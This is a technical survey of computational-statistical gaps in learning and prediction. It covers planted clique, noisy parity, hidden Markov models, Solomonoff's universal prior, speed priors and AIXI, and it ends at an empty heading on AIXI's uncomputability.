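Each set of $k$ people is a hypothesis, and all sets have equal prior weight. A set's weight drops to zero if any two members aren't friends. The remaining sets all have the same likelihood, so the posterior is uniform over the groups of $k$ mutual friends in the network.

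Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that the largest group of mutual friends in a purely random network of $n$ people very probably has close to $2\log_2 n$ members. An exhaustive search can therefore find a planted group that is slightly larger. For a million people, $2\log_2 n$ is about 40, and a random network contains on average only $2 \times 10^{-43}$ groups of 40 mutual friends, so the posterior puts almost all its weight on a planted group of that size.

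Known polynomial-time methods need $k$ to be of order $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 here. A planted group of 40 adds about 390 friendships to the network, but the number of friendships in a random network has a standard deviation of about 354,000. Each member gains about 20 friends, compared with a standard deviation of 500 in a person's number of friends. A group of 1,000 adds about 250,000 friendships, enough to start showing up in the total.

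Exhaustive search is infeasible in a network of a million people, because there are about $10^{192}$ sets of 40 people. Building groups of mutual friends one person at a time avoids most of these sets, but the network still contains about $4 \times 10^{46}$ such groups of 16.

A faster approach guesses a few members of the planted group and keeps only the people who are friends with all of them. If the guesses are right, the rest of the planted group remains, but each guess removes about half of everyone else. Each extra guess lets a method find groups smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but multiplies the number of attempts by about $\sqrt n$. The best nearly linear-time method before 2026 found groups as small as about 607 in a network of a million people. Finding a group of 40 would take eight guesses and about $n^6 = 10^{36}$ steps. The number of guesses grows with $\log n$, so the running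 time isn't polynomial.

Kunisky and Mao reduced these times in September 2026 by counting small patterns, such as trees, in which each friendship counts as $+1$ and each missing friendship as $-1$. The table gives the approximate number of steps for a million people, ignoring constants and lower-order factors.

| Size of planted group | Earlier methods | Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
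| 332 | $10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 152 | $10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 76 | $10^{30}$ | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |

These are large savings, but for any fixed exponent the group must still be of order $\sqrt n$. Cryptographers still rely on the problem's hardness. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) uses it in a public-key encryption scheme. Its conjecture is that for some group size $n^\delta$ with $\delta < 1/2$, even algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time can't reliably detect the group.

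### Parity with noise

The same kind of gap occurs in a simple prediction game. Nature picks a secret subset of the $n$ positions uniformly at random. In each round the learner sees $n$ random bits and predicts whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd. It then receives a label that is wrong 10% of the time.

Let $n = 1{,}000$. Each label gives at most about 0.53 bits about the secret, so the learner needs at least about 1,900 examples to identify it. With 2,500 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that fit at least 90% of the labels is below $10^{-98}$. The total log loss of the mixture over all $2^{1000}$ subsets is at most 693 nats above that of the true secret. A learner that always forecasts one half loses 0.37 nats more per round than the true secret, so its excess loss passes 693 nats after about 1,900 rounds. No known polynomial-time learner does noticeably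 better than always forecasting one half when $n$ is large.

Without noise, the problem would be easy. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown positions, and Gaussian elimination solves about $n$ of them in about $n^3$ steps. But elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If each label is right with probability $\frac12+\epsilon$, the sum of $t$ labels is right with probability

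$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2\epsilon)^t.$$

Here $2\epsilon$ is 0.8. Adding 500 equations leaves an advantage over guessing of less than $10^{-48}$.

In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to add far fewer equations. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes their method. It divides the positions into about $\frac12\log_2 n$ blocks, here five blocks of 200. It sorts the examples into piles that have the same bits in the last block, then adds one example in each pile to the others, which turns all their bits in that block into 0. It repeats this for the other blocks until it finds sums that contain a single 1. Each such sum combines at most 32 examples, so it reveals whether one position is secret with an advantage of about 0.0004 over guessing, and a vote among tens of millions of sums determines the answer.

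However, the method needs more than $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, examples to fill the piles. In general it takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ examples and about as much time. Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that slightly more than $n$ examples can be enough, because the learner can make the rest by adding together random groups of real ones. This raises the time to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. Kothari and colleagues report that nobody has improved on either rate in more than 20 years.

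Improper learning, which allows predictions of any form, doesn't avoid the difficulty. An efficient learner that predicted noisy parities well could also distinguish their labels from fair coin flips, which no learner can predict better than chance. Cryptographers assume this task is hard when they use parity with noise to build pseudorandom generators and encryption.

Limited memory creates a gap even without the noise, and the proof of this gap requires no unproved assumption. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) credits Ran Raz with proving that a parity learner whose memory grows more slowly than $n^2$ needs exponentially many examples. Gaussian elimination uses about $n^2$ bits of memory, which is a million bits here.

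Much recent cryptography is based on *learning with errors*, a relative of this problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for some versions that needs only slightly more than $n$ examples. The algorithm's time and memory still grow as $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, and the analysis doesn't directly cover the structured version used in the encryption standard ML-KEM.

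### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol from each. With $k$ states and $m$ symbols, it has $k(k-1)+k(m-1)$ free probabilities, or 100 for ten states and two symbols. A learner that ignored the states and tabulated what follows each string of 20 symbols would need to estimate about a million probabilities. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) confirms that the best possible prediction error for hidden Markov models is much smaller than the error of such tables, even when the tabulated strings are moderately long.

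Achieving this error can require solving parity with noise. A model with about 4,000 hidden states can emit 1,000 random bits, track the parity of the bits at the secret positions, emit that parity with 10% noise, and start again. Predicting every 1,001st symbol is then equivalent to the game above.

Yet simple tables predict well *on average*. In *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant study a learner that forecasts from how often each symbol has followed the last $\ell$ symbols. If the data come from a model with $n$ hidden states and $\epsilon$ is above $1/(\log n)^{1/4}$, a window of order $(\log n)/\epsilon$ brings the forecasts within an average distance of $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those made with the true model and the entire past. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

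The mixture bound explains why a short window can be enough. A learner that knows the model but sees only the window can treat each of the $n$ possible states at the start of the window as a hypothesis. Over the window's $\ell$ symbols, its expected total loss is at most $\ln n$ nats more than if it had known the starting state, or $(\ln n)/\ell$ nats more per symbol. For 4,000 states and a window of 83 symbols, this bound is 0.1 nats per symbol.

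A learner that doesn't know the model also has to fill in the table, and there are about $10^{25}$ binary strings of length 83. With an alphabet of $d$ symbols, the theorem needs a sequence of length $d^{c\ell}$ for some constant $c$. For fixed $d$ and $\epsilon$ this is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent grows like $1/\epsilon$. Sharan and his co-authors prove that windows of length $\ell$ are necessary in general. They also show that, for large alphabets, no polynomial-time method can succeed with much less data. The second result assumes that, for certain random constraint problems, no efficient algorithm can certify that every assignment violates many constraints.

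A forecaster's average loss can be close to the ideal forecaster's even if it fails on the symbols that matter. In the parity model, only one symbol in 1,001 is predictable, so always forecasting one half loses just 0.0004 nats or so per symbol more than the ideal forecaster. A learner can therefore satisfy the short-window guarantee without learning the parity.

### Sparse regression

Online sparse regression has a similar gap between regret and running time, but its hardness is worst-case. With 1,000 features, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 of them, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 54. A slow learner can therefore keep its regret low, but the earlier hardness result of Foster and colleagues applies to every polynomial-time learner. It holds even if the learner may look at more features than the rule it competes with, up to a factor logarithmic in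 the total number of features.

*The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) shows that, under several conjectures, exhaustive search is essentially optimal in the worst case for the offline problem. If the conjectures hold, no algorithm runs in time $N^{(1-\epsilon)k}$ for any constant $\epsilon > 0$, where $N$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number each rule uses. These hard cases may never arise under a prior that generates well-behaved features, as in the earlier result under restricted isometry. Planted clique and parity with noise appear hard even in typical cases, so a Bayesian can't avoid the difficulty in the same way.

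### How strong is the evidence?

A proof that planted clique or parity with noise has no polynomial-time solution would also prove that P differs from NP, so researchers rely on indirect evidence.

*Reductions* link the problems by converting a random instance of one into an instance of another with the right distribution. If planted clique is hard, so are versions of sparse principal component analysis and of finding an unusually dense part of a network. An efficient algorithm for any of these problems would therefore disprove the conjecture that planted clique is hard, though a reduction can't prove that conjecture.

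Other evidence comes from the geometry of solutions. In the network of a million people, fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of 20 mutual friends contain even one member of a planted group of 40. A random walk that adds and removes people can therefore move among groups of this size without getting any information about where the planted group is. In some other problems, any two good solutions are either nearly identical or very different. This is called the *overlap gap property*, and it defeats algorithms whose output changes only gradually as the data change. It doesn't rule out other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, which doesn't search by small steps.

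The most widely used evidence comes from *low-degree polynomials*. The number of friendships in a network is a polynomial of degree 1 in the yes/no data, and the number of triangles has degree 3. To tell a planted distribution $P$ from a purely random one $Q$, a polynomial $f$ should have clearly different averages under the two. The *advantage* at degree $D$ is

$$\max_{\deg f \le D} \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_Q f}}.$$

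For the number of friendships, this ratio is about 0.001 with a planted group of 40 and 0.7 with a group of 1,000. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, under certain conditions, no polynomial-time test works if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above $\log n$. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the method and discusses how far its bounds count as evidence.

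The low-degree conjecture had to exclude noiseless parity, which Gaussian elimination solves although low-degree polynomials can't. It therefore required some random noise in the data and a planted distribution that doesn't depend on how the vertices are labelled. In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, Holmgren and Wein (2020) found a counterexample that exploited the exact form of the noise, suggested a repair, and showed that the labelling condition is necessary.

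*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a version of the low-degree conjecture that relates higher degrees to longer running times. In its counterexample, polynomials of degree up to $n^c$, for some constant $c > 0$, have no advantage, so under the conjecture the problem should take time exponential in a power of $n$. But an algorithm based on error-correcting codes solves it in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, even with noise.

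This left the polynomial-time version open until July 2026, when Mao (2026) disproved it too in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao constructs networks in which each vertex has a hidden list of bits, and an algebraic formula determines from two vertices' lists whether they are linked. Every small set of links is distributed exactly like fair coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But multiplying entries of the network's table produces a matrix whose rank is lower than it would be if the links were coin flips, and a computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the network. The test still works when a small fixed share of the links is replaced by coin flips.

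These examples are artificial, but the method has also failed on ordinary problems. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* gives one example, detecting that many of the data points lie in a lower-dimensional space. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, calls wrong predictions an expected failure in algebraic settings. *Sum-of-squares*, a powerful family of optimisation methods, has similar limits. Kothari and colleagues prove lower bounds that, by the usual reading, mean it would need about $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time to certify that certain noisy linear systems have no good solution. Their own algorithm certifies this in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time.

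For parity with noise, then, the low-degree bounds are weak evidence, and the main reason to believe in the gap is that people have long tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm. The evidence is stronger for planted clique, because random walks, sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials all fail near the same clique size, and nobody has found exploitable algebraic structure in the problem. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the relationships between these frameworks aren't fully understood, so they may agree partly because they share the same limitations.

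Worst-case beliefs can be wrong too. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from 1999, held that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time $2^{\epsilon n}$ for some constant $\epsilon > 0$. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that count satisfying assignments in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This count is the normalising sum of the clause game. OpenAI's proof has no practical effect, since Dias and Lima (2026) calculate in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no speed-up until the formula's size is a number with more than a billion binary digits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older hypothesis survives, under which no algorithm runs in time $2^{n^{1-\epsilon}}$, and that it preserves most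 of the known lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents. Neither the conjectured hardness of planted clique nor that of parity with noise has been refuted.

### More data, weaker targets and other models

Extra data can replace computation. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), the researchers who proved that the VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs ended their paper by asking about such trade-offs. *Noisy k-XOR*, a sparse form of parity with noise in which each example involves only $k$ random positions, shows how large the effect can be.

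With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and 10% noise, about 2,000 examples are enough in principle to tell the labels from coin flips. Among 30 million examples, about 55 pairs involve the same five positions. The two labels in such a pair agree 82% of the time if there is a secret and 50% if there isn't, so counting agreements quickly reveals whether there is one. Recovering the secret takes at most about $n$ times as many examples, according to Bangachev.

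Between these extremes, more data can reduce the running time. Suppose the noise rate is $n^{-0.7}$, still with $k = 5$. Matching pairs takes about $n^{2.5}$ examples. Algorithms from 2024 need just over $n^{2.2}$, and Bangachev's method from October 2026 needs just over $n^{1.9}$ and still runs in polynomial time. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) uses only $n^{1.8}$, but its running time is exponential in about $n^{0.1}$. For dense parity, no polynomial amount of extra data is known to reduce the running time this much.

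A learner that can't collect more data can accept a weaker target. It can aim for low average error, which it can achieve for hidden Markov models by predicting from a short window of recent observations. It can also try to detect that a pattern exists without finding it. Detection is sometimes easier than finding the pattern, though in planted clique the known efficient methods for both tasks need a clique of order $\sqrt n$ vertices.

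The learner can also change its model. Context tree weighting, for example, is fast and its guarantee holds for any data, but the guarantee is only relative to the best tree. On the parity sequence, a tree too shallow to reach all the secret positions predicts the noisy parity no better than chance. A mixture over such trees would therefore satisfy its regret bound and still fail to predict the one predictable symbol in every 1,001.

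## What does it cost to predict with a universal prior?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over all computer programs. It would predict noisy parity almost as well as a mixture designed for that problem, and would learn any other pattern that a short program can generate. But no program can calculate its forecasts. Mixtures over programs with a time limit are computable, but whether a computer can run them quickly depends on whether secure cryptography is possible.

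### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads an endless series of fair coin flips as its program and prints bits that it can't erase. *Solomonoff's prior* $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p$ runs over the inputs that make the computer print $x$ before it reads any further, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits.

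If a program of $k$ bits prints the whole sequence, the total log loss is at most $k$ bits by the usual mixture bound. A learner that always guesses the likelier next bit then makes at most $k$ mistakes, however long the sequence is, because whenever it guesses wrong, the mixture gave the true bit a probability of at most $1/2$ and lost at least one bit. The data may also be random, as long as some program can compute their probabilities. If a predictor that knows these probabilities makes $E$ errors on average, the learner makes $E + O(\sqrt E)$, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

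Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than that of $x$. Solomonoff corrected this flaw by rescaling the two probabilities in each round.

### No computable predictor is universal

Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1963 that if a predictor is a program, its adversary can be a program too. In each round, the adversary runs the predictor on the sequence so far and chooses a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most $1/2$. The resulting sequence is computable by a program only slightly longer than the predictor.

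If the predictor is a program of 10,000 bits, it loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols of this sequence, while Solomonoff's mixture loses little more than 10,000. So no computable predictor can match the mixture's guarantee, which means the mixture itself can't be computable.

A program can still approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs all inputs in parallel and adds $2^{-|p|}$ whenever some $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total rises toward $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how far below it remains. A forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both terms keep rising, so the estimated forecast can move up or down. It converges to the right value, but its error can grow along the way.

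*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no program can approximate the mixture's forecasts from below. Suppose a program could. We give the mixture a run of 1s until the program's lower bound on the forecast of another 1 exceeds $1/2$. This must happen because the sequence of all 1s is computable, so the mixture's forecast of another 1 approaches 1. We then insert a 0, continue with 1s until the lower bound exceeds $1/2$ again, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the mixture gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below $1/2$, which contradicts the bound on the mixture's prediction error.

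Leike and Hutter worked out exactly how uncomputable each version of the prior is. The symbols in the table denote levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Approximable from below ($\Sigma^0_1$) | Only in the limit ($\Delta^0_2$) |
| $M$, rescaled | Only in the limit ($\Delta^0_2$) | Only in the limit ($\Delta^0_2$) |
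| Only programs that print forever | Not even in the limit ($\Pi^0_2$) | Not even in the limit ($\Delta^0_3$) |

The last row holds for at least some universal computers. Trying to repair the prior by leaving out the programs that stop printing makes it harder to approximate, because the learner would have to identify those programs.

### Is an uncomputable ideal useful?

Solomonoff thought the prior could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this defence conflicts with the reply to another objection, that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. For example, the simplest continuation of ten 0s is another 0 on one computer and a 1 on another. Defenders reply that any two versions of the prior give every string the same probability up to a constant factor, so their forecasts almost surely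 converge as data accumulate.

Computable approximations lack this property. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, to which another may give positive probability. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that two such learners may disagree more and more as they see the same data. A defender of the universal prior therefore can't appeal to both convergence and approximation.

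Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior if we choose a universal computer on which only that predictor finishes within the time limit. The advice to approximate the prior therefore gives almost no guidance, and it would be more useful to ask which assumptions suit the data.

These objections are convincing against an appeal to approximation alone. They are weaker when the approximation has its own guarantee for a stated class of sources, as the mixtures with time limits do.

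### What computable Bayesians can learn

Putnam's argument assumes that the predictor always answers. A program that may run forever on some histories can achieve more, as Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys*. Podnieks described such a learner in 1975. In round $n$, it runs the first $\log_2 n$ programs in parallel until one of them reproduces the data so far and prints another bit, then predicts that bit. If program number $N$ generates the sequence, the learner always answers from round $2^N$ on. Each wrong prediction eliminates a program, so the learner has made at most $\log_2 n$ errors by round $n$. Its error rate tends to zero on every computable sequence, but on other sequences it may run forever without finding a program that fits.

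Belot proves that a computable Bayesian can imitate any such learner. The Bayesian's forecast starts at $1/2$. If the learner answers after $k$ steps of computation, the forecast moves towards that answer by $10^{-(k+1)}$. We can compute this forecast to any accuracy, even though we may never find out whether it is exactly $1/2$. But the forecast always stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the Bayesian loses at least 0.97 bits per round even if the forecast favours the right bit every time.

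Some of this timidity is unavoidable. If a computable Bayesian becomes confident of the right forecasts on every sequence in a class, a single program can generate a list of sequences that includes the whole class. No program can generate such a list for all computable sequences. If a Bayesian learns a class too large for any such list, it must keep returning to forecasts near 50% on some sequences in that class, no matter how much data it has seen.

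A computable prior may also be unable to reflect a learner's certainty that its data are computable. Call a sequence *self-describing* if it starts with some number $k$ of 0s followed by a 1, and program number $k$ computes it. After the first 1, a simple program can predict the rest of such a sequence by running program $k$. Belot shows that if a computable prior favours the right bit in all but finitely many rounds of every self-describing sequence, it can't give probability one to the set of computable sequences.

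### Charging programs for their running time

A *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$, the two priors are

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_p \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

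where the first formula, for Schmidhuber's prior, holds up to a constant factor. In the variant, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. All the strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a total probability of at most $1/t$.

The loss is still small. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps. The variant gives them a probability of at least $2^{-1000}/n^2$, so its log loss on a million symbols is at most about 1,040 bits, of which 40 come from the running time. Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for random data whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. If a predictor that knows the probabilities has an expected loss of $L$, the variant's extra loss is at most

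$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

They prove such a bound for Schmidhuber's prior only when the data are deterministic.

Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, and computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. The difference comes from the total contribution of programs longer than $\ell$ bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, this is at most $2^{-\ell}$, so after $n$ symbols a direct calculation can stop at programs whose length is proportional to $n$. Under the variant, we know only that a program needs at least one step to read each of its bits, which limits the total contribution to $1/\ell$. The calculation may therefore have to include programs of about $2^n$ bits, of which there are about $2^{2^n}$.

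Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, by Putnam's argument. If a program could compute the forecasts that quickly, the adversary could also generate its sequence in polynomial time. The prior's loss on that sequence would then have to grow only like $\log n$, but the adversary forces a loss of about one bit per round. Unlike most hardness results, this one needs no unproved assumption. Prediction takes less time when the data are simple. If the sequence is computable in polynomial time, prediction takes only polynomial time with Schmidhuber's prior and exponential time with the variant.

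### Prediction and one-way functions

Putnam's adversary has to run the predictor, so it needs at least as much time as the predictor. His argument therefore does not rule out a learner that can predict every source that runs faster than it does.

Let $Q^t$ be the distribution of the universal computer's output when it runs for $t$ steps on $t$ coin flips. We can easily sample from $Q^t$ by flipping the coins and running the computer. Suppose a program of $s$ bits generates the data within the time limit, perhaps using random numbers. The coin flips begin with this program with probability about $2^{-s}$, so $Q^t$ gives every sequence at least about $2^{-s}$ times its true probability. By the mixture bound, the total loss of $Q^t$'s forecasts is only about $s$ bits more than that of the true probabilities.

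Making those forecasts is the hard part because the learner must condition on the data. It has to find random coin flips that make the computer print the history, then see what the computer prints next. Finding those flips means inverting the function that turns coin flips into output. If one-way functions don't exist, a polynomial-time algorithm can invert it for typical outputs. If they exist, cryptographers can expand a short random seed into a long string of bits that no polynomial-time learner predicts noticeably better than chance.

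Efficient prediction is possible on average, for all efficiently sampled sequences, if and only if one-way functions don't exist. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin outlined this idea in 1990, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied the missing details in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that it would be an excellent place for machine learning, although it was supposed to be the worst of all worlds, with neither fast algorithms nor cryptography.

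Their learner needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{s}{\epsilon^2\delta}$$

for its forecasts to be within $\epsilon$ of the true probabilities in all but a share $\delta$ of rounds. Over $m$ rounds, the average excess loss is at most about $s/m$ per round. With this many rounds, it is below $\epsilon^2$ in all but a share $\delta$ of them, and a standard inequality turns an excess loss of $\epsilon^2$ into an error of about $\epsilon$. If $s = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this comes to about a million rounds, ignoring constants.

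The words "on average" matter because a source may contain secret information that an efficient process could hardly have produced. The learner's running time is exponential in the *computational depth* of this information. The depth of a string $x$ is

$$-\log_2 Q^t(x) - K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, with no time limit. A table showing which programs halt is deep, because it has a short description but takes extremely long to compute. An efficient process produces a string of depth $k$ or more with probability at most about $t \cdot 2^{-k}$, so the learner is fast for almost all sources that such processes generate.

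### Splitting the history into advice and context

*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives a learner that works for every efficient source, including those with deep secrets, but it needs a stronger assumption. The assumption is that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every string $x$ of $n$ bits, a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x) + O(\log n)$, where $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. This would be true if every NP problem were easy on average. It would also rule out one-way functions, so most cryptographers presumably believe it is false.

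The 2023 method conditions on the entire history, whose depth can be as large as $s$. With a 1,000-bit secret, the running time could be about $2^{1000}$. The new learner divides the history into blocks and conditions only on the symbols of the current block, called the *context*. It gives the completed blocks to the universal computer as *advice*, which programs can read as extra input.

Once earlier blocks have revealed part of the secret, programs can read it from the advice, so it no longer adds to the depth of later blocks. The whole sequence has a depth of only about $s$. Under the assumption, the average depth of a block, given the blocks before it, is at most about

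$$\frac{s}{b} + O(\log t)$$

for $b$ blocks. With $b = s/\log_2 t$ blocks, the average is of order $\log t$. The depth is then at most of order $(\log t)/\delta$ in all but a share $\delta$ of blocks, which gives a running time of about $t^{1/\delta}$, up to a constant in the exponent.

The learner can't treat everything as advice, because some programs ignore the advice and together they always keep a fixed share of the weight. Even if the source printed the same string every time, the forecast error would never fall below some positive constant. Conditioning on a block of about $(\log_2 t)/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ symbols removes this error. Multiplying the number of blocks by their length again gives $s/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds.

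For $s = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and a source that runs for about a million steps, the learner would use 50 blocks of 20,000 symbols, ignoring constants. Its running time would be about $10^{60}$, which is polynomial in $t$ for any fixed $\delta$ but impractical. If the learner accepts bad forecasts in half of the rounds, the running time falls to about $10^{12}$.

### Sampling without conditioning

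If one-way functions exist, a learner can sample from a time-bounded universal distribution but can't condition it. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, June 2026) showed that sampling alone is enough for the more limited task of predicting the yes/no labels of points without forecasting which points will appear.

Before the game starts, nature draws all $T$ points from an unknown distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. The points may otherwise depend on one another in any way, while smoothed data allow less dependence. A fixed rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ determines the labels. Neither the points nor the rule depends on the learner's predictions.

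The learner samples from a universal distribution $\mu$. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that samples nature's points within the time limit, $\mu$ gives every sequence of points at least about $2^{-K}/K^2$ times its true probability. The learner then does the following:

1. It draws sequences from $\mu$ and collects a sample of their points.
2. It uses an oracle to list every labelling of the sample that the class allows. By Sauer's lemma, their number is polynomial in the sample size for fixed $d$.
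3. It trains one classifier on each labelling.
4. It runs exponential weights over these classifiers as the real points arrive.

One of the labellings is the correct one, and the classifier trained on it rarely disagrees with the true rule on sequences from $\mu$. On nature's sequence, the expected disagreement can be larger by a factor of at most about $K^2\,2^K$. The regret is therefore of order

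$$d\log T + d\,K^2\,2^K,$$

and the running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and in nature's own running time.

For fixed $K$ and $d$, the average regret tends to zero, but this may take a very long time. With $K = 20$ and $d = 1$, the second term is about 420 million, and few interesting simulators fit into 20 bits. With $K = 1{,}000$ and the same $d$, it is about $10^{307}$. If we count $K$ as part of the problem's size, the guarantee fails the strict definition of efficient learning for the same reason as Pitt's delaying trick. Voitovych and colleagues note that a learner with time exponential in $T$ could reduce the regret to about $d\log T + dK$, which would be roughly 1,000 mistakes for $K = 1{,}000$.

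They also prove that two other weaknesses are unavoidable for a learner that can only sample, even if it samples from nature's true distribution:

- **Running time.** It must grow exponentially with $d$ for some classes. A learner whose samples and oracle calls are too few has regret proportional to $T$.
- **Labels outside the class.** In the agnostic case, learning can be impossible. For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, any learner that draws a limited number of samples can have regret proportional to $T$, even though the labelling rule is fixed in advance.

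Both limits disappear if the learner can sample conditionally, meaning that it supplies the points so far and receives a random continuation. If the simulator's distribution has Kullback–Leibler divergence $\Delta$ from nature's, a learner with an optimisation oracle achieves regret of order $\sqrt{dT(1+\Delta)}$ in polynomial time, even if the labelling rule lies outside the class. For the universal distribution, $\Delta$ is at most about $K$, so the exponential term in $K$ would also disappear, but conditioning that distribution is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

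Less general simulators avoid the problem. Suppose each point is an unknown matrix times the previous point, plus Gaussian noise, as in many models of physical systems. Voitovych and colleagues show that the learner can efficiently condition a mixture over all such matrices with a Gaussian prior. For points with $n$ coordinates, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\,n^3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the data are insufficient to identify the matrix.

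## What do AIXI and its approximations have to compute?

AIXI extends Solomonoff's mixture from predicting to acting. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal agent that learns any computable environment from scratch. To choose an action, it has to compute a mixture over all programs and search through all possible futures. Practical approximations replace one or both of these calculations and lose some of AIXI's guarantees.

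### Learning and planning

In each step $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. A hypothesis is a program $q$ that computes the percepts from the actions. If the agent plans as far as step $m$, AIXI's action in step $t$ is

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-|q|},$$

where $q$ runs over the programs that turn the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ into the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call the inner sum learning and the rest planning. Planning averages over the percepts that might follow each action, assumes that the agent then takes the best next action, and continues like this to step $m$.

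Planning would be slow even if the mixture were fast to compute. In noughts and crosses, an agent that doesn't know the rules can't exclude impossible positions, so it must consider 9 moves and 19,683 boards at each step. Looking 9 steps ahead produces about $10^{47}$ sequences. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that planning is undecidable in some partially observable environments, even when the agent knows the environment.

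### What AIXI guarantees

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but other agents can do better in particular environments.

The mixture's prediction bound still holds. If the shortest program for the true environment has $K$ bits, the expected squared errors of the forecasts add up to at most $K\ln 2$, or 693 for a program of 1,000 bits. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, but it covers only forecasts of what follows the actions the agent takes.

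A badly chosen prior can therefore make an agent lose reward for its entire lifetime, whereas it adds a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", which gives high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. Every computable environment still has positive weight, but the agent follows the policy and so never collects the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

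### How uncomputable is AIXI?

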